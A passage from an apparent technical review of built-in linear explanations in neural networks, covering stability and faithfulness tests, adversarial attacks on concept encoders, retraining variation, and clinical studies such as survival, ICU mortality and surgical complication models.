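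The comparison with SHAP favours the generated coefficients, because SHAP returns contributions. For the function x1 + 3·x2, the correct contributions change by up to three times as much as the measurements, so SHAP's L̂ is 3 even when its answer is exactly right, while the correct coefficients are constant and have an L̂ of 0. However, the search for the worst neighbour favoured LIME, SHAP and the other methods. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could use gradients to search on their own network, but had to limit the search to 40 trials for LIME and 200 for the others, which may have missed worse cases.

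Stable explanations can also give false reassurance. In one example from the COMPAS data, two people differ only in whether they are African American, and the network trained with the gradient penalty gives similar explanations for their scores. This is the right result only if the network also treats the two people similarly.

### An attack through the concepts

When a network learns its own concepts, the explanation consists of both the coefficients and the concepts they multiply. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the concept encoder, the network that computes h(x). Starting from an image x with label y and a target image x_t from another class, they looked for an altered image x* that minimizes

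‖h(x*) − h(x_t)‖ + λ·L_y(f(x*), y)

The first term pulls the concepts towards those of the target, and the second keeps the network's classification the same. No pixel could change by more than 0.3.

In Zheng and colleagues' main example, the network still classified a slightly altered 9 as a 9, but the image's 12 concepts now resembled those of a 2. Across the test set, an image's concepts after the attack were typically closer to those of an image from another class than they had originally been to those of any image from the same class. The coefficients hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues had expected the coefficient generator to respond as it would to a 2, and they did not explain why it didn't.

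The 2018 stability measure cannot detect this attack because it divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts. If the coefficients change by 0.1 and the concepts by 5, the ratio is 0.02. Zheng and colleagues made the same point with PrototypeDL, a network that measures an image's distance to 15 learned example digits and multiplies the distances by fixed weights, so its L̂ is exactly zero everywhere. Before the attack, an image of a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. Afterwards, its closest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, though the network still predicted a 2.

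A network that multiplies raw blood tests has no concept encoder to attack, and a doctor can check the displayed values against the record. But the network's coefficients can still change while its score stays the same. If the patient (2, 4) becomes (2.3, 3.9), the (7, 0) network again outputs 14, but θ_1 falls from 7 to 6.09. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, report that earlier work attributes such attacks to a gap between predictions and explanations. They call it an open question whether this applies to models that learn to predict and explain together. It applies to the (7, 0) network, because its coefficients can vary without changing the score.

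### Retrained networks

Training a neural network involves chance. The random seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the initial weights and the order of the training cases. A retraining test trains the network again with only the seed changed and compares the explanations for the same patient.

*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) trains 200 text classifiers with identical settings and different seeds, keeps those whose accuracy does not differ significantly, and then keeps only texts to which all the remaining models give the same label. This ensures that differences between explanations are not simply due to worse models or different predictions. For a risk score, one would instead keep only patients whose scores are nearly equal under all the networks.

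*Agree to Disagree* (2021) summarizes the comparison in one number. For two trained networks a and b, S_(a,b) is the average distance between their explanations over all cases, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Consistency is then

C = 1 − (1/α)·Σ S_(a,b)

where α is the number of pairs. Suppose three training runs give the patient (2, 4) the coefficients (1, 3), (7, 0) and (5, 1). The first measurement then accounts for 14%, 100% and 71% of the score. If the distance between two runs is the difference between these shares, the three distances are 0.86, 0.57 and 0.29, and C is 0.43. A developer who looked only at accuracy would notice nothing, because all three networks can compute the same function.

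Networks with equal accuracy may also compute different functions. Suppose the second measurement is exactly twice the first in every patient in the data. The functions x1 + 3·x2 and 7·x1 then give every patient the same score. The correct coefficients for a network that computes 7·x1 are (7, 0), and they differ from another network's (1, 3) because the two networks respond differently to each measurement. The earlier network also displays (7, 0), but it responds to changes like x1 + 3·x2, so its coefficients are wrong.

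An experimenter can tell these cases apart by comparing the slopes of the retrained networks as well as their coefficients. If the slopes agree but the coefficients do not, at least one network's coefficients are wrong about the effects of its measurements. If the slopes differ too, each explanation may be faithful to its own network, but the data do not determine which one describes the patients. In both cases, a doctor who wants to learn about the disease has reason to distrust the coefficients.

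The closest measurements on built-in explanations come from neural additive models. These use a separate small network for each feature and add up the outputs, so a feature's contribution depends only on its own value. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) trained such models with 60 seeds on California house-price data. A feature's importance varied considerably between seeds. For pairs of correlated features, such as longitude and latitude or the numbers of bedrooms and households, the results formed two clusters, as if the training runs had divided the credit between the two features in two different ways. The contributions of households and population largely cancelled each other out.

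The cause is correlated features, as in linear regression. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) explains that here, however, whole functions can shift from one feature's contribution to another's with little effect on the total. A coefficient generator can also let each coefficient depend on every other feature, so its explanations could vary more.

*Curve Your Enthusiasm* reduced the variation by penalizing correlations between the features' contributions, and the models remained highly accurate. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes this as a way of stabilizing the estimates. However, such a penalty makes the training runs agree by favouring one of several equally accurate explanations, so their agreement is not evidence that the data support that explanation over the others.

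Equally accurate models with different designs can also give different explanations. In *CoxSE*, Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues (2024) adapted self-explaining networks to survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as death. They generated data with the log-risk 0.44·x0 + 0.66·x1 + 0.88·x2. Their network and an additive one ranked the subjects by risk almost equally well, with concordance indices of 67.68 and 67.67 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), but the additive network ranked the three features incorrectly by importance. Alabdallah and colleagues think this supports their penalties on the coefficients. A simpler cause is also possible, because they rank features by average absolute contribution. Adding 5 to one feature's contributions and subtracting 5 from another's can change that ranking without changing any score.

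Other retraining studies used post-hoc explanations. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that on average 40–60% of the most important units in a neural network's explanations differed between seeds. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) varied the model's seed and the explanation method's seed separately, with five of each, for predictions about students in online courses. The model's seed had a large effect on the importance scores, much larger than that of the method's seed. Built-in coefficients need no separate explanation method, so they avoid only the smaller source of variation.

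A developer could average the scores of several trained networks. Because each score is a sum of contributions, the averaged score's built-in explanation is the average of the networks' coefficients. Averaging makes the coefficients less dependent on the seed but does not correct them. For the three training runs above, the averaged coefficients are (4.33, 1.33), while the true slopes are (1, 3).

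### Splitting a change in risk

In hospital, a network may score the same patient every hour, and doctors often care most about how the score has changed. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis risk of 40%, which is good news if the risk was 70% before and alarming if it was 10%.

With generated coefficients, a score can change because the measurements changed, because the coefficients changed, or both. Let θ and x be a coefficient and its feature at one hour, and θ′ and x′ the same two numbers an hour later. The change in the contribution is

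θ′·x′ − θ·x = ½(θ + θ′)·(x′ − x) + ½(x + x′)·(θ′ − θ)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the mixed terms θ·x′ and θ′·x cancel. Summing over all features and adding the change in the intercept gives the exact change in the score:

Δf = Σ (mean coefficient × change in feature) + Σ (mean feature × change in coefficient) + Δb

Suppose a patient's measurements change from (2, 4) to (3, 4) and the coefficients change from (1, 3) to (0, 4), with no intercept. The score rises from 14 to 16. Multiplying the change in measurements, (1, 0), by the mean coefficients, (0.5, 3.5), accounts for 0.5 of the rise. Multiplying the change in coefficients, (−1, 1), by the mean measurements, (2.5, 4), accounts for the remaining −2.5 + 4 = 1.5.

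Using means is a choice, and other choices also give an exact total:

| Split | From the measurements | From the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coefficients, mean features | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Old coefficients, new features | 1 | 1 |
| New coefficients, old features | 0 | 2 |

The first row is the average of the other two, so it does not depend on whether one changes the measurements or the coefficients first.

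Only the first measurement changed, so if the generator reads nothing but the two measurements, that change caused the whole 2-point rise. None of these splits shows this. A network with θ_1 = 3 − x1 and θ_2 = 1 + x1 would behave this way, but its displays would show the first measurement's contribution falling from 2 to 0 and the unchanged second measurement's contribution rising from 12 to 16. A doctor who compared the two displays would attribute the rise to the wrong measurement. Similarly, in a network such as RETAIN, which reweights earlier visits when a new one arrives, old and unchanged diagnoses can seem to cause a rise.

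Rerunning the whole network avoids this. Kim and colleagues compare the current score with the score the network would have given if the previous values had been carried forward in place of the latest measurements. They then add the new values in random orders and average each one's effect, which approximates the Shapley values. These averages add up to the difference between the two scores. In the example, the first measurement would get both points. They tested the method on an ordinary recurrent network, using intensive-care and sepsis data. By their own removal-based measures, it explained changes up to 62% better than existing methods, and it took 33% less time.

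*Delta-XAI* similarly adapts 14 existing explanation methods to explain changes in a prediction. Carrying earlier values forward can produce unrealistic records, because a patient's measurements tend to change together. *DynSHAP* (2026) explains survival predictions that change over time. It finds that conditional replacements, which are predicted from the rest of the record, give more realistic histories than marginal ones.

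### Explaining an alert

Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, studied a practical form of this problem, in which a doctor sees a patient in the morning, dozens of new results arrive, and a warning system then reports that the risk of death has risen. They used records of more than 50,000 hospital stays, about 8% of which ended in death, and compared the predicted risk 12 hours after admission with the predicted risk every two hours until hour 24. An alert occurred when the risk had risen by a factor of at least 1.5, to at least 0.2.

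Their best method, temporal integrated gradients, compares the patient's record with one in which nothing has changed since the doctor's visit. If the temperature was 99°F at noon, 100.1 at one o'clock, 100.2 at two and 100.9 at three, and the doctor came at half past one, the comparison record contains 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. The method averages the network's slope for each measurement along the path between the two records, then multiplies that average by the change in the measurement. A small change to a temperature of 102°F may have no effect on the predicted risk, but the path from 98°F to 102°F crosses the fever threshold, where the risk is sensitive to temperature. Both records contain the same tests at the same times, so a worried doctor's decision to order a test does not count as a change.

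An intensive-care doctor and two medical students jointly reviewed 40 alerts and judged whether the three results each method selected indicated that the patient was getting worse. For a second task, detecting acute kidney injury, a selected result was correct if it was a recent creatinine or urine value, because those values define the label. The table shows the share of selected results that were correct.

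| Method | Risk of death | Kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| Random recent results | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Gradients | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Attention weights | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Odds ratios of abnormal values | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The attention weights are the only built-in explanation here, and on the first task their 95% interval (0.23 to 0.43) overlaps the interval for random selection (0.16 to 0.33). The difference between the two best methods is also well within the uncertainty. Odds ratios come from simple statistics on which values accompany death, so a method can score well in this evaluation without using any information from inside a network.

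The study therefore measures plausibility more than faithfulness. The alerts came from a different model than the explanations, and Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts. In one of their examples, a lung volume of 500 ml was associated with high risk although it is a normal value. This was partly because hospitals measure lung volume only in patients on ventilators, and partly because doctors often set the ventilator to exactly 500 ml in serious cases. A faithful explanation could include this value, but a medical rater would probably reject it.

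### Overlapping windows and smoothness over time

Many networks read a sliding window, such as the last 24 hours, so successive windows contain mostly the same measurements. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether explanations rank these shared measurements in the same order. They placed each real series at the top, in the middle or at the bottom of a larger frame of random noise, trained networks on all three versions, and applied three post-hoc methods. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, with 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Its averages over five data sets and three methods had these ranges:

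| Network | Lowest average τ | Highest average τ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| TCN (convolutional) | −0.03 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | −0.11 | 0.32 |

The LSTM's explanations were consistent merely because they gave high importance only to the last time points. On power demand data, they recovered at most 27% of the real measurements, and none in several settings. The other networks' low consistency is harder to interpret, because a network may process a measurement differently depending on its position in the window, in which case a faithful explanation should differ between windows.

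Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed a score for smoothness over time. If E(x_t) is the explanation at hour t, d is a distance and T is the number of hours, then

ERI-T = 1 / (1 + (1/(T − 1))·Σ d(E(x_t), E(x_{t+1})))

A value of 1 means the explanation never changes. For the patient whose coefficients change from (1, 3) to (0, 4), the ordinary distance is 1.41 and ERI-T is 0.41. If different units made the measurements ten times as large and the coefficients ten times as small, ERI-T would be 0.88. Scores are therefore comparable only between explanations on the same scale. Unlike L̂, ERI-T also does not divide by the change in the measurements, so a patient whose condition changes quickly tends to get a lower score.

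Sengupta and colleagues prove a lower bound on ERI-T, assuming that the explanation changes at most L_E times as much as the network's hidden state, its internal summary of the series so far. The bound doesn't show that a particular network is stable, because L_E may be large and someone has to estimate it. They also assume a stable period. They say explanations should change smoothly when inputs do, and abruptly only when the underlying process changes. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases, so the tester has to decide which hours were stable before calculating ERI-T.

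The results show that smoothness alone proves little. On recordings of brain activity, the average change between successive explanations was 0.0042 for a random baseline, 0.0121 for SHAP and 0.0236 for integrated gradients. The random explanations were the smoothest, but they were by far the least stable when Sengupta and colleagues added noise to the input.

### Consistency without faithfulness

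An explanation can be consistent without being faithful. A network with zero coefficients and the whole score in its intercept has an L̂ of 0 and an ERI-T of 1, and retrained copies that collapse in the same way give identical explanations. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation is useless even though it gets the highest possible score. In one of their experiments, a constant explanation had an ERI-T of 1, but a model using the features it ranked highest had an R² of about 0. Multiplying gradients by inputs gave an ERI-T of only 0.21, but a model using the features that method ranked highest had an R² of 0.87.

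Some post-hoc methods are consistent because they hardly depend on the network. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) gradually replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones. The explanations from two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. Such explanations would also agree between training runs. Generated coefficients would normally change in this experiment, since the randomized weights produce them, but that change would not show whether the coefficients were correct before the weights were randomized.

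Consistency is not necessary for faithfulness either. In the synthetic experiment with the outcome 1 + x1 + x2 + x1·x2, the correct slopes are 1 + x2 and 1 + x1. They change as fast as the measurements do, so a faithful explanation has an L̂ of 1 and a collapsed one has an L̂ of 0. In the ReLU example, the coefficient of x1 jumps from 3 to 8 when x1 passes 3. L̂ can therefore be arbitrarily large for two patients just on either side of that value, although both explanations are exact. A clinical event, such as the start of a haemorrhage, may also change how much each further drop in blood pressure matters, and the explanation should then change abruptly. A developer who selects the network with the smoothest explanations may be rejecting networks that capture such changes correctly.

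A change in the coefficients is more informative when compared with a change in something else, such as the slopes. If two patients have the same slopes but different coefficients, the coefficients must be wrong for at least one of them. The (7, 0) network gives coefficients of (7, 0) for the patient (2, 4) and (2.5, 0) for the patient (4, 2), but its slopes are (1, 3) for both. Anyone who can calculate the slopes can also compare them with the coefficients directly, a stronger test that also detects errors that are the same for every patient.

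A hospital often can't run the network on altered inputs and has only a log of past measurements, coefficients, intercepts and scores. It can still apply one hour's coefficients to the next hour's measurements. In the example above, the old coefficients (1, 3) predict a score of 15 for the measurements (3, 4), but the network gave 16. This error of 1 is the part assigned to the coefficients in the split that uses old coefficients and new features. If this part (together with any change in the intercept) is regularly large, the displayed coefficients are a poor guide to the patient's next score.

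The coefficients may change for a legitimate reason if they depend on a separate context, such as a new diagnosis, because they can still be correct for any fixed context. An auditor can therefore start with hours in which there was no new diagnosis or treatment and the measurements varied by no more than the laboratory's error. No clinical event justifies large changes in the coefficients during those hours.

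## What tests on clinical models have found

Clinical studies of built-in explanations usually measure how well a model predicts and show its explanations for one or two patients. Few test whether the explanations are faithful or stable, so the evidence that these models are accurate is much stronger than the evidence that doctors can rely on their coefficients.

### Survival of critically ill patients

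In *Personalized Survival Prediction with Contextual Explanation Networks*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018) used two public intensive care data sets to predict how long patients survive. SUPPORT2 has 9,105 patient records, from which they selected 50 variables. The PhysioNet 2012 data have 4,000 records, each with 37 measurements taken at irregular times over 48 hours.

The networks divide the future into intervals and generate separate coefficients for each, so a risk factor can count heavily in the first weeks and little a year later. The SUPPORT2 model covers three years in 156 weekly intervals. The full explanation for one patient therefore has at least 7,800 coefficients (50 × 156).

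The main test measured accuracy. The table gives the percentage of patients whose survival each model predicted correctly at the time when half of the patients had died or left the study.

| Model | SUPPORT2 | PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|
| Cox model, a standard survival regression | 73.7 | 69.6 |
| Linear model for each interval, same coefficients for everyone | 89.3 | 85.1 |
| Deep network with coefficients for hidden features | 89.6 | 86.3 |
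| Contextual explanation network | 90.8 | 87.5 |

Patient-specific coefficients added 1.5 percentage points over shared ones on SUPPORT2 and 2.4 on PhysioNet. The PhysioNet gain may have come from additional data, because the coefficient generator received the whole 48-hour series, while the model with shared coefficients received only the last value of each measurement.

To illustrate the explanations, Al-Shedivat and colleagues plotted the coefficients over time for two SUPPORT2 patients, one predicted to survive and one predicted to die. From a chart of this kind, they noticed that the network relied on "hospdead", which records whether the patient died in hospital, and they removed this variable from the data. A linear model with the same coefficients for every patient would probably have exposed the same error, but the example shows that displaying coefficients can help developers find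 mistakes in their data.

The published charts suggest that other leaks remained. Four of the seven influential features they show describe events after the patient entered the study, including the length of the hospital stay and the patient's condition in the second month. If a patient dies in the first month, the second-month condition is missing. The network receives missing values as −1, which may reveal the death.

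In both data sets, the context and the features overlap. In SUPPORT2, the generator and the linear readout use the same 50 variables. In PhysioNet, the readout uses the last values of the time series that the generator takes as input. Both networks could therefore encode the prediction in their coefficients, a failure that Al-Shedivat and colleagues described. They reported the entropy check for this failure only on the poverty data, and they ran their experiments with noisy and missing features on handwritten digits and film reviews. The clinical results thus concern accuracy and, for two patients, the plausibility of the explanations.

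### Heart failure and breast cancer

In *A point-wise linear model reveals reasons for 30-day readmission*, Yamashita, Shibahara and Kuwata (2020) designed a coefficient generator to explain why a patient with heart failure was likely to return to hospital within 30 days. They describe the method and test it on artificial data points, but leave the clinical results to a later article, so this preprint offers no evidence about explanations for real patients.

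The artificial data consisted of a small circle of points inside a larger one. A network that generated the coefficients directly failed to learn a good boundary between the circles. A second version succeeded by generating a list of factors η(x) and multiplying them by fixed weights w:

θ(x) = w ⊙ η(x)

This form seems to help training, but it does not make the coefficients unique. The network can output any η, so it can still produce any coefficients if no weight in w is zero.

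In *Deep learning generates custom-made logistic regression models*, Shibahara, Wada and colleagues (2023) applied the second version to 810 breast tumours with data on 17,837 genes. The network had to assign each tumour to one of five subtypes. The PAM50 test defines these subtypes by the activity of 50 genes, so they could check whether those genes appeared in the network's explanations.

They first turned the coefficients into a ranking for each subtype:

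1. For each patient, take every gene's contribution and subtract its average contribution among patients with similar coefficients.
2. Let each patient vote for the 10% of genes with the highest results.
3. Rank the genes by comparing the votes of patients with the subtype to the votes of all others.

The top 500 genes included 41 of the 50 PAM50 genes. This total appears to combine the lists for all five subtypes, which could contain up to 2,500 genes. A random selection of that size would include about seven PAM50 genes. Ordinary logistic regression did slightly better, with 44.

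This tests plausibility, because it compares the explanation with how the labels were made, not with the network's behaviour. Many genes are active together, so a network could predict the subtypes from genes outside the 50. A faithful explanation of that network would score poorly on this test.

Shibahara and colleagues also trained models on copy numbers, which record how many copies of each gene a tumour has. The network's top genes then included 15 of the 50, and logistic regression's included 14. The two models were also similarly accurate. On copy numbers, the network's AUROC was 0.862 and logistic regression's was 0.853. On gene activity, the figures were 0.975 and 0.985. Neither difference was statistically significant.

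Although equally accurate, the two copy-number models relied on largely different genes. For each subtype, Shibahara and colleagues listed the genes that each model ranked highly for that subtype only, and the two models' lists shared between 37 and 206 genes. The researchers attribute the differences to the network's ability to model non-linear relationships. Chance in training could also contribute, and comparing several networks trained with different seeds would show how much.

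Another of their results gives a reason to test whether the coefficients already contain the answer. They projected the factors η from the copy-number model into two dimensions, and basal-like tumours, one of the five subtypes, were separate from the rest. When they did the same with the products η ⊙ x, which the model multiplies by its fixed weights, all subtypes formed a single cluster. The patient-specific part of the coefficients may therefore reveal the subtype more clearly than the products do. Correct coefficients can also reveal the subtype, so swapping features between patients would provide better evidence.

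Shibahara and colleagues then looked for genes whose activity correlated with η and found many that control cell division. This is biologically plausible because cell division is central to cancer. But nine of the ten leading groups of genes were the same for DeepCC, an ordinary deep network without linear coefficients, so the finding provides little evidence about the linear explanation. Shibahara and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores cannot show which genes determine η, so claim (d), that the display shows why the network produced these coefficients, remains unsupported.

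### Organ failure scores in intensive care

A list of 100 weighted measurements can be hard for a doctor to use, so *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction* (Kumar, Yu and colleagues, 2022) explains the risk of death through six organ systems. It uses the SOFA score, with which doctors already rate the failure of each system (lungs, heart and circulation, liver, kidneys, nervous system and blood clotting) from 0 to 4.

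Their data came from 22,944 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Of these patients, 8.9% died in hospital. At every hour, one part of the network predicts the worst score that each organ system will reach in the next 24 hours, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Another part generates a relevance score for each system, also between 0 and 1. The probability of death within 24 hours is

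p = σ(Σ α_j·e_j)

where e_j is the predicted organ score, α_j is its relevance and σ converts a logit to a probability. In the terms used for other networks, α_j is the coefficient and e_j the feature.

As printed, this formula cannot give a probability below 50%, because none of its terms can be negative and a logit of zero corresponds to 50%. Most patients in intensive care have a much lower risk of dying within a day, so the program presumably includes an intercept or another step that the formula omits. If so, the display is incomplete without it, and an intercept that varied between patients could account for much of the prediction.

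Kumar and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between their network, with an AUROC of 0.909, and a similar one without the explanation, with about 0.92. Their results for the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to performance on rare outcomes, are inconsistent. The values in the text are nearly equal, at 0.224 and 0.227, but a graph in the same paper shows 0.348 with the explanation and 0.406 without it. If the graph is right, the explanation noticeably reduces accuracy.

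They also plotted the predicted organ scores against the actual ones and judged the agreement fairly good for all six systems. This supports the feature labels. If the network displays a high kidney score, the patient's kidneys are probably failing or about to fail. But the comparison does not test the relevance scores, which could be wrong even if all six organ predictions were perfect.

The evidence about relevance comes from one patient, who died 80 hours after admission. The network gave the most weight to the liver for the first 20 hours and then to the kidneys. As the predicted risk rose, it also gave more weight to the lungs and nervous system. Kumar and colleagues report no ratings by doctors, though a doctor might find this sequence reasonable. Comparing the relevance scores with discharge diagnoses for many patients would test plausibility more broadly.

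Organ scores also make it harder to trace a prediction back to the measurements. Kumar and colleagues point out that bilirubin, which determines the liver score, can rise because of gallbladder disease or the breakdown of red blood cells. The network would then attribute the risk to the liver although the problem lay elsewhere.

### Complications after surgery

Of these studies, *Self-explaining Hierarchical Model for Intraoperative Time Series* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2022) tests a linear explanation most extensively. It uses records of 111,888 operations at a hospital in St. Louis to predict delirium, pneumonia and acute kidney injury. Each record has 56 variables, such as heart rate and drug doses, over as many as 600 minutes, for up to 33,600 data points per patient.

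Their model, SEHM, uses attention to compress the record into a shorter series, from which a recurrent network makes the prediction. A separate linear model with generated coefficients approximates the recurrent network's output. This is not strictly a built-in explanation, because the prediction does not pass through the coefficients. The coefficients therefore cannot pass a hidden answer to the prediction, but the contributions are also no longer guaranteed to add up to the score, so even claim (a) needs a test.

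Li and colleagues compared SEHM's explanations with several post-hoc methods and with RAIM, an earlier clinical network that uses its attention weights as explanations. They measured three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the average squared difference between the sum of the contributions and the predicted probability.
- **Faithfulness:** how quickly the output falls as the 2,000 highest-ranked data points are removed, about 6% of a full record.
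- **Stability:** how much the explanation changes after a small change to the input, estimated as a Lipschitz constant.

| Method | Local accuracy (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.296 | 0.193 | 12.39 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.324 | 0.114 | 10.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.318 | 0.275 | 5.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.265 | 0.332 | 8.96 |
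| RAIM | – | 0.151 | 5.32 |
| SEHM | 0.233 | 0.558 | 3.55 |

SEHM had the best result on every measure, and Li and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant. The faithfulness result is the strongest evidence because it comes from removing data and observing the output. On this test, SEHM scored well above DeepLIFT, a post-hoc method that compares the network's internal activity with a reference input. However, the comparison lacks a random ranking, so it does not show how much the output would have fallen if data had been removed at random.

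SEHM ranked first for local accuracy, but its average squared error of 0.233 is unimpressive. Always answering 50%, regardless of the patient, would give an error of at most 0.25, because no probability is more than 0.5 away from that answer. SEHM is barely below this limit, and the other methods are above it. SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients may have done badly because their contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. If the comparison left out that reference, it made these methods look inaccurate.

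SEHM's own error may result from its training. A penalty pushes its coefficients towards the slopes of the recurrent network, but the formula has no intercept. As with self-explaining networks, coefficients that equal the slopes usually don't add up to the output. In addition, the penalty applies to the compressed series rather than the original measurements. Li and colleagues obtain a coefficient for each original measurement by multiplying the coefficients of the compressed series by attention weights. These weights depend on the measurements, so the resulting coefficient may not equal the measurement's true effect.

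The stability result is less surprising, since another penalty limits how fast SEHM's coefficients can change. It still shows that the training worked.

To assess plausibility, an anaesthesiologist reviewed the explanations for two operations. Li and colleagues compared SEHM with DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP, showing three of the 56 variables over the last 100 minutes. In the first case, only SEHM highlighted a period when the patient received drugs that affect blood pressure and heart rate. Kernel SHAP instead highlighted high breathing rates that were probably an instrument error. In the second case, only SEHM highlighted the changes as the patient woke up.

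These judgements favour SEHM, but a network can rely on an instrument error, and a faithful explanation should then include it. Similarly, the other two methods were criticised for highlighting the end of surgery, when there were few measurements, but the network may have relied on that period. Li and colleagues designed SEHM to use gaps in the record as information, and they report that this improves its predictions. However, SEHM enters a missing value as zero, so the value's contribution is zero whatever its coefficient. The contributions therefore cannot show when a gap affected the prediction.

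In *Interpretable Additive Recurrent Neural Networks For Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, Rahman, Chang and Rubin (2021) attribute the difficulty of interpreting recurrent networks to interactions between features, interactions over time and non-linear transformations. They restrict the network to an additive design, which limits interactions between features. If each measurement has its own term in the sum, a creatinine result cannot change the contribution of blood pressure. A developer would still need to retrain such a network to see whether contributions shift between correlated measurements, as happened in the additive models of house prices.

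### Attention as an explanation

RETAIN, RAIM and many other clinical networks use attention, and developers have often presented the attention weights as a ready-made explanation. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effects of removing words. They could also replace the weights for a given text with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction.

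Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time, whereas a real network has to produce the weights for all texts with the same parameters. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. They trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights, which was harder for some data sets than for others. On some tasks, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so the learned weights could explain little.

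The dispute resembles the one over generated coefficients. In both cases, determining whether the displayed numbers describe the effects of the inputs requires a test on the trained network, because showing that alternatives exist does not settle the question.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, ran such tests on MIMIC-IV. They predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task, they trained a recurrent network called StageNet, an attention-based transformer, and a version of StageNet with an added attention layer. They then applied six explanation methods and a random ranking to about 1,000 cases per task.

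They scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which is higher for better rankings, and counted how often one method beat another. Three tasks and three networks gave nine comparisons, or six for the method that requires an attention mechanism.

| Method | Wins against the random ranking |
|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 |
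| GIM | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT, LIME and GIM (a method developed for large language models) are too unreliable for these tasks. Chance alone would produce at least six wins in nine comparisons about a quarter of the time. The counts do not measure the size of the differences, but a method that sometimes does worse than a random ranking is a poor basis for a medical explanation.

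Gradient-weighted attention also beat integrated gradients in four of six comparisons and was about 15 times faster. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 cases in the mortality task would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with Kernel SHAP. They therefore recommend attention as an efficient and faithful explanation "when leveraged properly".

The successful method in Fan and colleagues' study multiplies the attention weights by gradients, which measure how the output responds to those weights, and then combines the results across layers. The study did not test attention weights alone, so its result does not contradict Jain and Wallace. Plain attention weights did worse in other clinical studies. In the surgery study, RAIM's weights had less than half of DeepLIFT's faithfulness score, although the two explained different networks. In Hardt and colleagues' study of risk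 alerts, medical raters found attention weights only slightly more plausible than random results.

The benchmark's findings are limited because some of its networks predicted poorly. The transformer predicted the length of stay correctly in only 24% of cases, compared with 59% for StageNet. Fan and colleagues report that gradient-weighted attention gave good results except on the transformer, and suggest that the transformer's poor training was the cause. For diabetic ketoacidosis, all three networks were more than 99% accurate, but mainly because the condition is rare. Their F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, were between 0.06 and 0.17, where 1 is perfect, so even a faithful explanation of their predictions may not be useful to a doctor.

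None of the three networks generates linear coefficients, so the benchmark does not test built-in linear explanations. But Fan and colleagues have published their code, and a developer could rank a patient's measurements by their contributions to the prediction and run the same removal tests with the same random control.

### Studies and tests

Some of the missing tests would have required little extra work. Shibahara and colleagues trained each type of model 10,000 times while tuning and evaluating it, and Li and colleagues repeated each accuracy experiment ten times. Both groups used these runs to measure performance but did not report whether the retrained networks gave the same patient the same explanation. Swapping features between patients and applying frozen coefficients to nearby inputs need only one trained network, but none of these studies reports either test on clinical data.

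The table lists the tests that each study reports for its clinical models. A dash means that the test does not apply.

| Test | Al-Shedivat and colleagues, survival | Shibahara and colleagues, breast cancer | Kumar and colleagues, intensive care | Li and colleagues, surgery | Fan and colleagues, post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the predictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
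| Plausibility | Charts for two patients | Overlap with 50 known genes | Chart for one patient | One specialist, two operations | No |
| Faithfulness: removing features | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random ranking as a control | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Faithfulness: frozen coefficients on nearby inputs | No | No | No | No | – |
| Spurious explanations: coefficients alone or swapped features | No, only on poverty data | No | No | – | – |
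| Stability: similar inputs | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stability: retrained networks | No | No | No | No | No |
| Stability: successive time points | No | – | No, only a chart | No | No |

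## Why clinical data weaken the tests

Test results on hospital records are harder to interpret than those in the examples with two measurements. In those examples, every patient has both measurements, and either can change without the other. Hospital records rarely meet these conditions.

### Correlated measurements

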